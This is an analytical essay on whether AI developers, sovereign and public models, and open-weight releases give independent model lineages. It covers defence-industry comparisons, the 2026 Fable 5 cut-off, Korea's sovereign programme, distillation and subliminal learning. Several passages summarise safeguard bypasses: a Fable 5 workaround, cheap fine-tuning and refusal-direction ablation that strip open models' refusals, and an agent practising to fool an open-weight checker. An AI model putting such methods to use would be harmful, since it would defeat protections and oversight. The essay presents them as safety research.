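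The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, fell from 51 to 5. It also gives the number of suppliers for each kind of weapon.

| Product | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
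| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Expendable rockets | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the fall in supplier numbers happened within eight years, and no category recovered. The count has problems, though. It lists Boeing and Lockheed Martin as the two rocket suppliers in 2020, although they had sold launches through one joint company since 2006, and it omits SpaceX.

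The Department now regards the resulting consolidation as a danger and promises closer scrutiny of further mergers. In February 2022 Lockheed Martin dropped its purchase of Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of missile engines, after the FTC sued (Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security's—Not Competition's—Sake*). The Department's evidence of harm is mixed. It concedes that studies have found no strong link between consolidation and higher prices, and its stronger complaints, about vulnerable supply chains and weaker incentives to innovate, are harder to measure. Perry's policy also had a reasonable basis, since the alternative was to pay for many half-empty factories.

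Two findings about how defence suppliers disappear also apply to AI. First, mergers accelerate when money gets tight. A 2018 study that the Department cites found defence deals worth $10 billion to $11 billion a year when budgets fell, against $4.5 billion a year during the growth after 2001. If investors lose patience with AI developers, a government may be tempted to recommend mergers, as the Department did in 1993. Second, a losing bidder often leaves the market because it cannot afford to keep its designers until the next contract. An AI developer can lose its pretraining team just as easily, as Inflection did.

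### What carries over to AI

The Air Force could discipline Pratt & Whitney because it bought most of the engines and could change each company's share. Governments lack this leverage over the leading AI developers, whose revenue comes mostly from private customers. Space launch is a closer comparison because SpaceX also has large private businesses. SpaceX now plans to fly Falcon 9, which the military relies on, less often in favour of Starship. Novelly says SpaceX seems to have built Starship with its own internet satellites in mind. An AI developer can likewise retire a model that an agency depends on.

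The cost of a second supplier also differs greatly between engines and AI models. Splitting engine orders raises the cost of each engine by roughly a tenth. Splitting an AI model's customers equally between two developers doubles the training cost per customer, although the total bill would less than double because it also includes the cost of serving customers, which is incurred either way. Having a second company run the same model, the equivalent of adding a second factory, costs almost nothing extra because anyone with the weights and enough chips can do it. An agency that bought Claude through several cloud providers would be well protected against an outage at one of them, but would have no protection against a flaw in Claude.

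Customers and investors already pay for several frontier models, so a government that wants a second one does not have to finance its development, whereas the US government had to finance the F136. It can instead approve an existing model for its networks and keep some work on it, which costs much less. Supporting a developer that private customers have abandoned, or a neolab that has none yet, would be harder because the government would have to pay for training. One $10 billion run would cost more than the estimated premium for the F-35's second engine, even after adjusting for inflation.

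The engine contest also depended on a fault that everyone could see. Pilots reported the stalls and mechanics counted the repairs, so the Air Force could ask for a warranty against both. Nobody can yet write a warranty against hidden misalignment. A buyer of AI models can still copy how the Air Force specified the product. It asked for an engine that fitted the aircraft and lasted longer, and let each company meet those requirements from its own starting point.

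Stable funding may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Congress funded the F136 against the Pentagon's wishes for several years, one budget at a time, and then stopped. The two-rocket policy has lasted longer, partly because it is written into law and partly because people see why it is needed whenever a launch fails. A model kept in reserve against misalignment would lack both kinds of support until Congress passed a similar law or a serious failure occurred.

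## Do public and sovereign models add independent lineages?

A government that doubts it can rely on private suppliers may sponsor a sovereign model, which is meant to keep the country from depending on foreign developers. A public model is one that universities or non-profit institutes build and share. Most of these programmes first aimed to serve national languages and industries. In June 2026 the American government gave other countries a more urgent reason to want them.

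### The Fable 5 cut-off

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government put both models under export controls on June 12. The order took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

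The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic says the danger was slight because every weaker model it tried, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in that finding. If it is right, foreigners lost access to a capability they could also get from a Chinese model.

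Allies got no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). The European Union still had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, as a Commission spokesman pointed out in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), so having a second supplier helped. But government concerns had also forced OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6 that month, and all three leading developers are American-owned. An order from Washington is therefore a common cause in the joint-failure formula, and a European buyer with three American suppliers is less well protected than it would be if their failures were independent.

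A country worried about being cut off from a model needs weights on its own machines, and it does not much matter who trained them. But guarding against a hidden flaw in that model requires weights that somebody trained separately.

Politicians mostly talked about the first worry. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) describes fears of an American "kill switch". French leaders wanted faster support for Mistral, a private French developer, and France cited the episode when announcing that it would replace the American data firm Palantir, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. In Seoul, the president's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned that the controls could return at any time and that Korea must keep building its own models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

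### What the programmes have built

The table lists one model from each of seven programmes. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are word fragments, and model size in parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the type of chip used for training.

| Model | Who paid | Training | Standing at release | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
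| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, 2025) | Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre | 15 trillion tokens, up to 4,096 GPUs | Near Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024 | Developers planned versions for law, health and climate |
| Solar Open2 (South Korea, 2026) | The state and the start-up Upstage | 12 trillion tokens, 2 million GPU-hours | 37 on an index where tenth place worldwide was 47 | Upstage's second model in the programme |
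| EuroLLM-9B (European Union, 2024) | EU research funds and public supercomputers | 4 trillion tokens, about 400 GPUs | Comparable to other small open models | A 22-billion-parameter version followed |
| Sarvam 105B (India, 2026) | The state and private investors | The state provided 4,096 GPUs for six months | Comparable to open models of its size | An earlier Sarvam model reused Mistral's weights |
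| LLM-jp-3 172B (Japan, 2024) | The state, through a national research institute | About 2 trillion tokens | Better in Japanese than GPT-3.5, a model of 2022 | Smaller versions followed |
| Falcon 180B (Abu Dhabi, 2023) | The government's research institute | 3.5 trillion tokens, up to 4,096 GPUs | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | By 2025 the largest successor had 34 billion parameters |
| Olmo 3 32B (United States, 2025) | Ai2, a non-profit institute, with public and Nvidia grants | About 6 trillion tokens, up to 1,024 GPUs | Near the best open models of its size | Third generation in under two years |

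All seven developers pretrained from scratch, so each added a lineage, but none of the models was at the frontier because their budgets were too small. Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B* reports two million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 GPUs for twelve weeks. A Korean official quoted in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, estimates that renting that many GPUs for six months costs about 40 billion won, or $30 million. That is about one three-hundredth of the cost of a $10 billion training run. In August 2025 America's National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for science. The same amount would cover Anthropic's full bill from SpaceXAI for a day and a half.

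OpenEuroLLM, the EU's main project for open language models, started in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million spread thinly across some twenty organisations. The EU's €20 billion plan for a handful of giant computing centres would give developers machines to use, but it does not specify who would train models on them.

A model's national label doesn't reliably show its lineage. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and the company G42 presented K2 Think, which they had fine-tuned from Qwen, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. A country running K2 Think on its own machines would have been protected from losing access to the model, but not from a flaw in Qwen. The university has since pretrained its own base model.

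Programmes also differ in whether they keep going. The Falcon team built one of the largest open models of 2023, then turned to much smaller ones. A model that nobody updates falls further behind, and its developers lose practice at large training runs. Ai2, with less computing power, has released a new generation of models about once a year.

Apertus may differ from commercial models in more than its weights. Its developers left out text from websites whose owners had refused AI crawlers, including text collected before the refusal. About 40% of its training text is in languages other than English. If shared errors come mainly from shared text, a developer with unusual data rules could lower b as well as raise n. I know of no study that has tested this on Apertus.

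### The South Korean competition

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams from 15 candidates for its sovereign model programme, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It planned to drop teams after each evaluation until two remained, and set a target of about 95% of the performance of the leading global models. It also required each team to build its model "from scratch".

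The ministry explained what that meant on January 15, 2026, when it announced the first results. According to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a team had to reset the weights and form new ones through its own training. The ministry encouraged teams to use open-source software and familiar designs, but they could not "free-ride" on someone else's training.

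By then the rule had already caused a public dispute. On January 1 Ko Seok-hyun, who runs another AI start-up, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had found a similarity of 96.8% between some sections of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which keep the signals inside a network at a steady size. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, disclosed the model's training records in a live-streamed public session the next day and argued that these parameters would look alike in any two language models. Ko apologised on January 3, as The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports.

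Kim's argument is mathematically sound. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If two unrelated lists have the same positive average and their numbers vary around it by about 18%, their expected similarity is 1/(1 + 0.18²), or about 0.97. A high score on parameters of this kind is therefore weak evidence of copying. The training records were much better evidence, but a developer has to be willing to show them.

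Upstage had reused some open-source code for running its model, as the code's licence allowed, and corrected the attribution. Critics made similar complaints about SK Telecom. The ministry's experts treated both cases as lapses in citing sources and cleared the companies.

Naver could dispute less because its own technical report disclosed that it had taken its video and audio encoders from an existing open model and left their weights unchanged. An encoder turns pictures or sound into numbers that the language model can process. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* identifies the source of the vision encoder as Qwen. Naver replied that the encoders were a small part of the system and that it could replace them with its own at any time. The ministry still disqualified Naver, which had scored well on performance. NC AI was eliminated in the same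 round for weak results.

The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* gives a different reason, that Naver had fine-tuned foreign models. In the transcript, which is the better source, vice-minister Ryu Je-myung instead criticizes Naver for not retraining the borrowed weights at all.

Researchers disagreed about the ruling. Cho Kyung-hyun of New York University called it regrettable because good systems combine parts from many places. Lee Kyoung-jun of Kyung Hee University thought the real issue was whether a borrowed part came with legal terms that could restrict its use later. Some observers asked whether an American encoder would have caused the same trouble.

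Whether Naver's model adds diversity depends on the flaw in question. A blind spot or hidden trigger in Qwen's encoder would have passed into Naver's model. But a model's aims probably come mostly from the part that reads and writes text, and the ministry did not object to that part of Naver's entry. As the ministry stated it, the rule also allowed a team to train new weights on text written by a foreign model, which might have mattered more than reusing an encoder.

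The rule also doesn't limit copying inside Korea. SK Telecom pretrained its 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 in about four months on about 1,000 GPUs, none of them supplied by the state. The company wants to use the model as a "teacher" whose outputs train smaller models for Korean industry, according to Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*. If that succeeds, many Korean companies could inherit the flaws of one domestic model.

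Naver did not plan to reapply, and a start-up called Motif Technologies took the vacant place. In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif too, although its model was the strongest on the best-known external benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Motif 3 scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Its score was the tenth highest in the world and the highest outside the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points in the ministry's evaluation, and the best and worst teams were 4 points apart on them. Experts and users awarded the other 60 points, and the ministry said that Motif had done worse on usability. This method is sensible for choosing a national product, but it removed the programme's most capable independent developer.

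### From five teams to one project

Soon afterwards the ministry began to doubt the tournament itself. The teams told it they could not catch up if the ministry kept dividing the GPUs among them. In October Ryu announced a separate frontier project to begin in 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state support, including 10,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that private investors must match the state's contribution, and that the developers might form one jointly owned company.

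A lawmaker quoted in 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*, put the private share at 11 trillion won, which would bring the total to 16 trillion won, or about $12 billion. That is nine weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Ryu called it unrealistic to try to match the richest American companies. He hopes to come close to the best Chinese models, which he thinks would be good enough for a great many uses (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*).

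The tournament continues alongside the new project, with two winners due in February 2027. Each can then join the frontier project or adapt its model for particular industries. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that this division will last, because he expects companies and public offices to choose the frontier model if there is one (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Japan has also moved in this direction. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to support a single new company with about one trillion yen over five years. Both governments would be replacing several weak lineages with one stronger one.

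### Is anything short of the frontier "sovereignty theatre"?

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues for exchanging them in *The Moonshot* (2026), which he wrote on the weekend of the cut-off. He claims that the best systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can rely on America to share those systems. He concludes that a country that accepts both premises must own a frontier model, built by methods known to work, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre".

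Leicht thinks that no single middle power could afford to develop frontier models or withstand American pressure to stop. He proposes a coalition that starts with the EU, Canada and Australia and could later include Britain, Japan and South Korea. Members would commit most of their money, staff and computing in advance, because Washington could otherwise tempt them away one at a time with data centres or exemptions from export controls. His plan would add a frontier developer, unlike proposals for an international project to replace all others. He still prefers negotiated access to American models, and he acknowledges that some readers will take the essay as proof that the plan cannot work.

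His argument is strong if both premises hold, and Korea's experience supports part of it, since Korean developers told the ministry that limited support would not close the gap. But the conclusion is too sweeping for a country that mainly fears another 19-day interruption. Such a country needs a model that can keep its tax offices and hospitals running during one, even if it is not the best in the world.

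The coalition would also do less for diversity than its cost suggests. It would add one lineage under a different government, which would help in a cut-off. But if it followed the leading developers' recipe to be sure of success, it would probably share that recipe's flaws. It would also need the engineers who now work on the national models.

The columnist Yoo Choon-sik defends more modest national efforts in *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy*. Critics say that basic models are becoming a commodity and that Korea may finish its own after the world has moved on. Yoo replies that companies that build only on foreign models must accept the licence terms and priorities of the models' owners. This is a good reason to own some model, but the critics can fairly answer that an open-weight foreign model meets much of the need free of charge.

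Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, wants public money to fund a research commons where scientists from many universities could work on large models without joining a private laboratory. He concedes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that its budget would never match those of the leading developers, but he expects the shortage to push researchers toward designs and safety methods that the leaders overlook. If he is right, the commons would add more diversity per dollar than a coalition copying the leaders. But a small budget can also have the opposite effect, if researchers can only afford to fine-tune someone else's model.

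### What a weaker model can do

A model behind the frontier could check a stronger one. Suppose both answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a payment looks fraudulent. The stronger model gets 50 wrong and the weaker one 250, and a person reviews every case where the two disagree.

| Errors of the weaker model | Cases to review | Errors found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the stronger model's | 275 | About 38 |
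| It also fails on 60% of the stronger model's errors | 240 | 20 |

Even in the better row, the reviewer gets about six false alarms for each real error, so this kind of check suits decisions that justify the labour. Its value depends heavily on how much the models' errors overlap. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that similarity between models rises with capability, which is a modest reason to expect a weaker model's mistakes to differ from a frontier model's.

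Reading records for signs of misconduct may suit a weaker model better, since noticing that an agent contacted a forbidden address is often easier than doing the agent's work. When METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol agents to study an incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol, an unrelated model would have been a useful second reader, even if it was less able. However, a capable agent that obtained the weights of an open-weight checker could practise fooling it. An agency could reduce this danger by fine-tuning its copy in private.

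Korea has gone furthest toward a sovereign model that is already in use as a fallback. SK Telecom, Kakao and KT are due to launch free public AI services based on Korean models on December 15, according to ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the project has reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services, but that figure depends on the tests chosen. The fallback would be weakest at finding software weaknesses, where the June cut-off hurt most. Organisations used Mythos 5 for this work because it was better at it than other models, and an ordinary chatbot would not have replaced it. The ministry has since chosen a consortium led by Naver to build a cybersecurity model, but has offered it at most 256 GPUs.

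Korea would also remain dependent on America for hardware. Its frontier project plans to buy Nvidia chips, so Washington could stop the next generation of models by blocking chip sales. It could not easily disable chips or model weights already in Korea, so a sovereign model protects a country well for months but less well over years.

A downloaded Chinese model would give the same protection against an American cut-off as a Korean one, and might be better. In November LG made an improved model, K-EXAONE 2.5, free to use. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, notes that even in LG's own tests it trailed China's GLM-5.3 on three of four published measures. Its predecessor had also scored below Chinese models on a test of professional knowledge in Korean, where one would expect a Korean developer to have the advantage. A Korean ministry that only wanted the best fallback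 would have little reason to choose LG's model. It would have a reason if it worried that DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM might share a flaw, or if it wanted people nearby who could repair the model.

Those people may be the most valuable product of these programmes, because skill in pretraining is scarce outside the leading companies. LG said it raised its overall benchmark performance by more than 70% in eight weeks, so a team that keeps working can improve quickly even from a low base. The Apertus and Olmo teams also help researchers elsewhere by publishing their training data and methods, which lets others retrain a similar model with one ingredient changed and see which flaws disappear. Such experiments could help measure how much of b comes from shared text, and outside researchers cannot run them on a closed model.

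A tournament is an awkward way to preserve this skill, because it withdraws support from teams that have just acquired it. Ryu himself said that the competition had left a stigma on the companies it eliminated. At the ministry's rental estimate, GPUs for all six teams that have taken part would cost about 480 billion won a year, roughly a tenth of the state's planned investment in the frontier project. Korea could fund both the teams and the frontier project, and would then still have several independent teams if the single project failed or turned out to have a serious flaw.

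## Do open-weight releases make AI models more diverse or more alike?

An open-weight release makes models more diverse if it brings another independently trained base model into wide use, but more alike if developers who would have trained their own adapt it instead. Most countries that want a model they control will not pay for a pretraining run, because they can download someone else's weights for free. Which effect is larger depends on who adapts the weights and what they would otherwise have done.

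### What a release gives outsiders

Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep running it during a cut-off like Fable 5's, but this protects only existing copies. Many downloads come from one site, Hugging Face, which Nvidia moved to buy in 2026.

Users can also keep a model after its developer has lost interest. In January 2025 Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. By August they had dropped out of the monthly top ten. Yet Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that from May 2025 to March 2026 about a tenth of the new adaptations uploaded to Hugging Face still started from Llama.

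Open weights also let outsiders record a model's internal activity, retrain it with one thing changed, or repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. At the latest editions of the three main machine-learning conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. But the weights alone don't reveal which training text caused an unwanted behavior. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. Some state-funded models, such as Apertus, do come with one.

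### Why a free base discourages new ones

Suppose a company needs a model for legal documents. It could pretrain a modest one for $5 million or fine-tune a free one for $5,000. The free one would probably work better too, because its maker spent far more than $5 million on it. Pretraining would mean paying a thousand times as much for a model that is probably worse, to protect against a flaw in the free one that nobody has found. Most of the benefit would go to other people, who would have one more independent model to turn to in a crisis. So each company sensibly builds on the free model, and they all end up with the same base.

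In *Competition, Innovation, and Research* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) expected open-weight releases to help companies that build applications, but to do little for competition among frontier developers, who also need computing power and staff. It warned that releases "may create the perception of more competition" while a few companies still control most of those resources. It also thought that open models could disrupt a monoculture by offering alternatives to the leaders' products, or create a new one if everybody adopted the same open model.

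### The family tree of public models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as derived if its makers trained, compressed or merged another model's weights. Reusing another model's design or code does not count. People who upload a derived model to Hugging Face can label it with the name of its parent. Lambert and Brand used these labels to trace the derivatives of about 1,500 prominent open language models, ignoring any with five or fewer downloads.

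American antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, and call a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. Although uploads to a website are not a market, the index gives a sense of scale.

| Month | Leading developer | Share of new derivatives | That share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mistral | 57% | 3,249 |
| August 2024 | Meta (Llama) | 44% | 1,936 |
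| February 2026 | Alibaba (Qwen) | 69% | 4,761 |

In each of these months, the leader's share alone would have passed the threshold. Open models have been concentrated for about as long as anyone has measured it, but the leader has changed twice. Qwen's share was 1% in January 2024. It stayed at 40% or more from May 2025, then jumped in early 2026. Chinese developers as a group accounted for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, and nearly all of those were based on Qwen.

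Later counts give total derivatives, not monthly shares. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026 that found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 82,506 of Google's models and about 58,000 of Meta's. By the end of November Qwen had passed 170,000, which fits the 180 to 210 new derivatives a day that Hugging Face saw earlier in the year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*, and presumably counts more kinds of copy. On Hugging Face's figures, Qwen has about half of the three developers' combined total. That is well below its share of new uploads, because years of Llama and Gemma adaptations are still online.

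All these figures probably overstate how many models share a single ancestor. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, and its different generations and sizes come from different pretraining runs, so Qwen is many lineages from one developer. These lineages are not independent, because Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of larger ones, according to its technical report, and the same staff presumably chose similar data for all the Qwen models.

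The concentration is also greatest among small models. Qwen leads among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which account for about 75% of downloads. Among those with more than 250 billion, DeepSeek has 47% of downloads. On OpenRouter, where people mostly use large models, DeepSeek's share of open-model traffic fell from a peak of 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026, when the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model released a month earlier. The open models closest to the frontier therefore became more varied while small adaptations became less so.

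Most people who adapt Qwen would never have pretrained a model. A student who fine-tunes it on cooking recipes does not reduce the number of independently trained models, and might otherwise have rented a closed model from one of the three leading developers. Diversity falls when the few dozen organisations that could pretrain a model decide to adapt an existing one instead. Even for them, adapting a free model can be a way to learn how to build their own, as it may have been for the Abu Dhabi university behind K2 Think.

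### How distillation blurs the tree

A model can inherit another model's behaviour without using any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts and saves the answers, including any reasoning the teacher shows. It discards answers that are wrong or badly formatted, then fine-tunes the student to predict the rest one token at a time. It may also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, with the grades serving as rewards in reinforcement learning.

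A developer that holds the teacher's weights can copy more than text. At every step a language model gives each possible next token a probability. If the teacher's probability for token i is p_i and the student's is q_i, the developer can train the student to minimise

−Σ p_i log q_i

which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Suppose the teacher gives "guilty" 70%, "liable" 25% and "responsible" 5%. One written answer would contain only one of these words, usually "guilty", but the full list also tells the student how good the alternatives are. A developer that can only buy answers through an API usually sees just the chosen words, so it needs many more examples to learn as much.

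Some of the most popular open models are mixtures of this kind. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples written by its own reasoning model, R1. By May 2026 people had downloaded the largest Qwen version 24.7 million times and the largest Llama version 4.6 million times. Sorting models by their weights puts one under Alibaba and the other under Meta, although both learned to reason from the same teacher. Outsiders can sometimes detect reused weights by comparing the weights of two models, but distillation doesn't copy the teacher's weights.

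American developers say that Chinese companies distil closed models without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and was disguising its methods. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said DeepSeek's requests included asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a checklist.

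Outsiders can't check the account records behind these figures. Chinese officials have rejected such charges as attempts to hold back Chinese companies. DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charges in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the reviewers that they had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but conceded that its base model had learned from the web, which contains a lot of text written by other companies' models. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. That is a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't help show whether the models have grown more alike.

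DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would be very little text for pretraining. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 300 million tokens, about one fifty-thousandth of Apertus's training data. Fine-tuning needs far less text, and DeepSeek's own work with 800,000 examples shows that a modest set can change a model substantially. The larger numbers of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax and Moonshot would be more than enough to pass on a style of reasoning.

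Distillation helps followers keep up with the leaders, so it probably raises n in the joint-failure formula. It also raises b, because the followers' models learn the habits of the leaders' models. A developer that trains its agents on transcripts of another company's agents will teach them any cheating that the developer's filters miss.

### Subliminal learning

Filters may also miss traits that pass between models through seemingly unrelated data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

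In a more worrying version, the teacher was a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to ordinary open-ended questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

The trait generally did not pass between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, apparently because both began training from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which a simple case can illustrate. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change Δ in them. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's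 outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If a developer trains the student to close that gap, by reducing the squared difference, the first small step changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which can never be negative. Whatever the lists of numbers contain, imitating the teacher cannot move the student's weights in a direction opposed to the teacher's change, and will normally move them partly along it. If the student starts from other weights, its J differs from the teacher's and this guarantee disappears. The argument covers one small step and a student that sees the teacher's full outputs. The owl experiment used many steps and only sampled text, so the mathematics makes the result less mysterious without quite proving it.

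Later researchers have narrowed the finding. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) reproduced it on one of Google's open Gemma models, but found that a few tokens in the data accounted for most of the effect and that paraphrasing usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, which costs much less. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its API fine-tunes models.

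If LoRA is the cause, a large developer that updates all of a model's weights faces less risk. But LoRA is popular with the hobbyists and small companies that adapt free models, and many of them start from the same base model. A hidden trait could then pass from one adaptation of a Qwen model to another through data that looks harmless. Separately pretrained models seem largely safe from this, which is a good reason to keep counting lineages by their weights even though distillation makes lineages less distinct. Separately pretrained models can still pick up habits that are visible in a teacher model's answers.

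### How far behind are open models, and who still pretrains them?

The engineer Sebastian Raschka has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing the date each open model's weights appeared with the date of the earliest publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives some of his results.

| Open-weight model | Days behind the closed model |
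|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |

The lag grows again until the next open release. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Other estimates are similar. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the lag at two to five months, and Mozilla calculates about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

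These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solved 69% of the tasks, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra 63%, and most of the open models tested scored below 10%. Flash is one of DeepSeek's smaller models, so this comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The estimates also compare open models only with closed models on public sale. Developers run unreleased models too, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier than the estimates suggest.

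More developers release open base models than the figures for derivatives suggest. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that Stanford researchers listed more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish strong models. One is Baidu, whose chief executive championed closed models until competition changed his mind. In the United States, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, IBM and the non-profit Ai2 have all released open language models. In the autumn of 2026, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and the young companies Thinking Machines and Reflection released open models that drew wide attention.

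Many of these developers give models away because they earn money elsewhere. Alibaba offers Qwen through its cloud service, and Nvidia sells the chips that run many AI models. A company can stop releasing models when its strategy changes, and governments have no leverage over that decision unless they have paid for the next model.

### A release cannot be recalled

Alibaba could not shut down Qwen the way OpenAI shut down its internal models in July 2026. It could publish a corrected version, but the old weights would stay on other people's machines and in other companies' products. Many users of those products would not know they contained Qwen. A flaw from pretraining could last in these products for years.

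Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used a single GPU to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's chat model until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the internal activity of each of 13 open chat models controls refusal. When they erased it, without any fine-tuning, the models mostly stopped refusing. These modified copies increase the number of models in use and the ways to misuse them, but they still have what their base model learned in pretraining.

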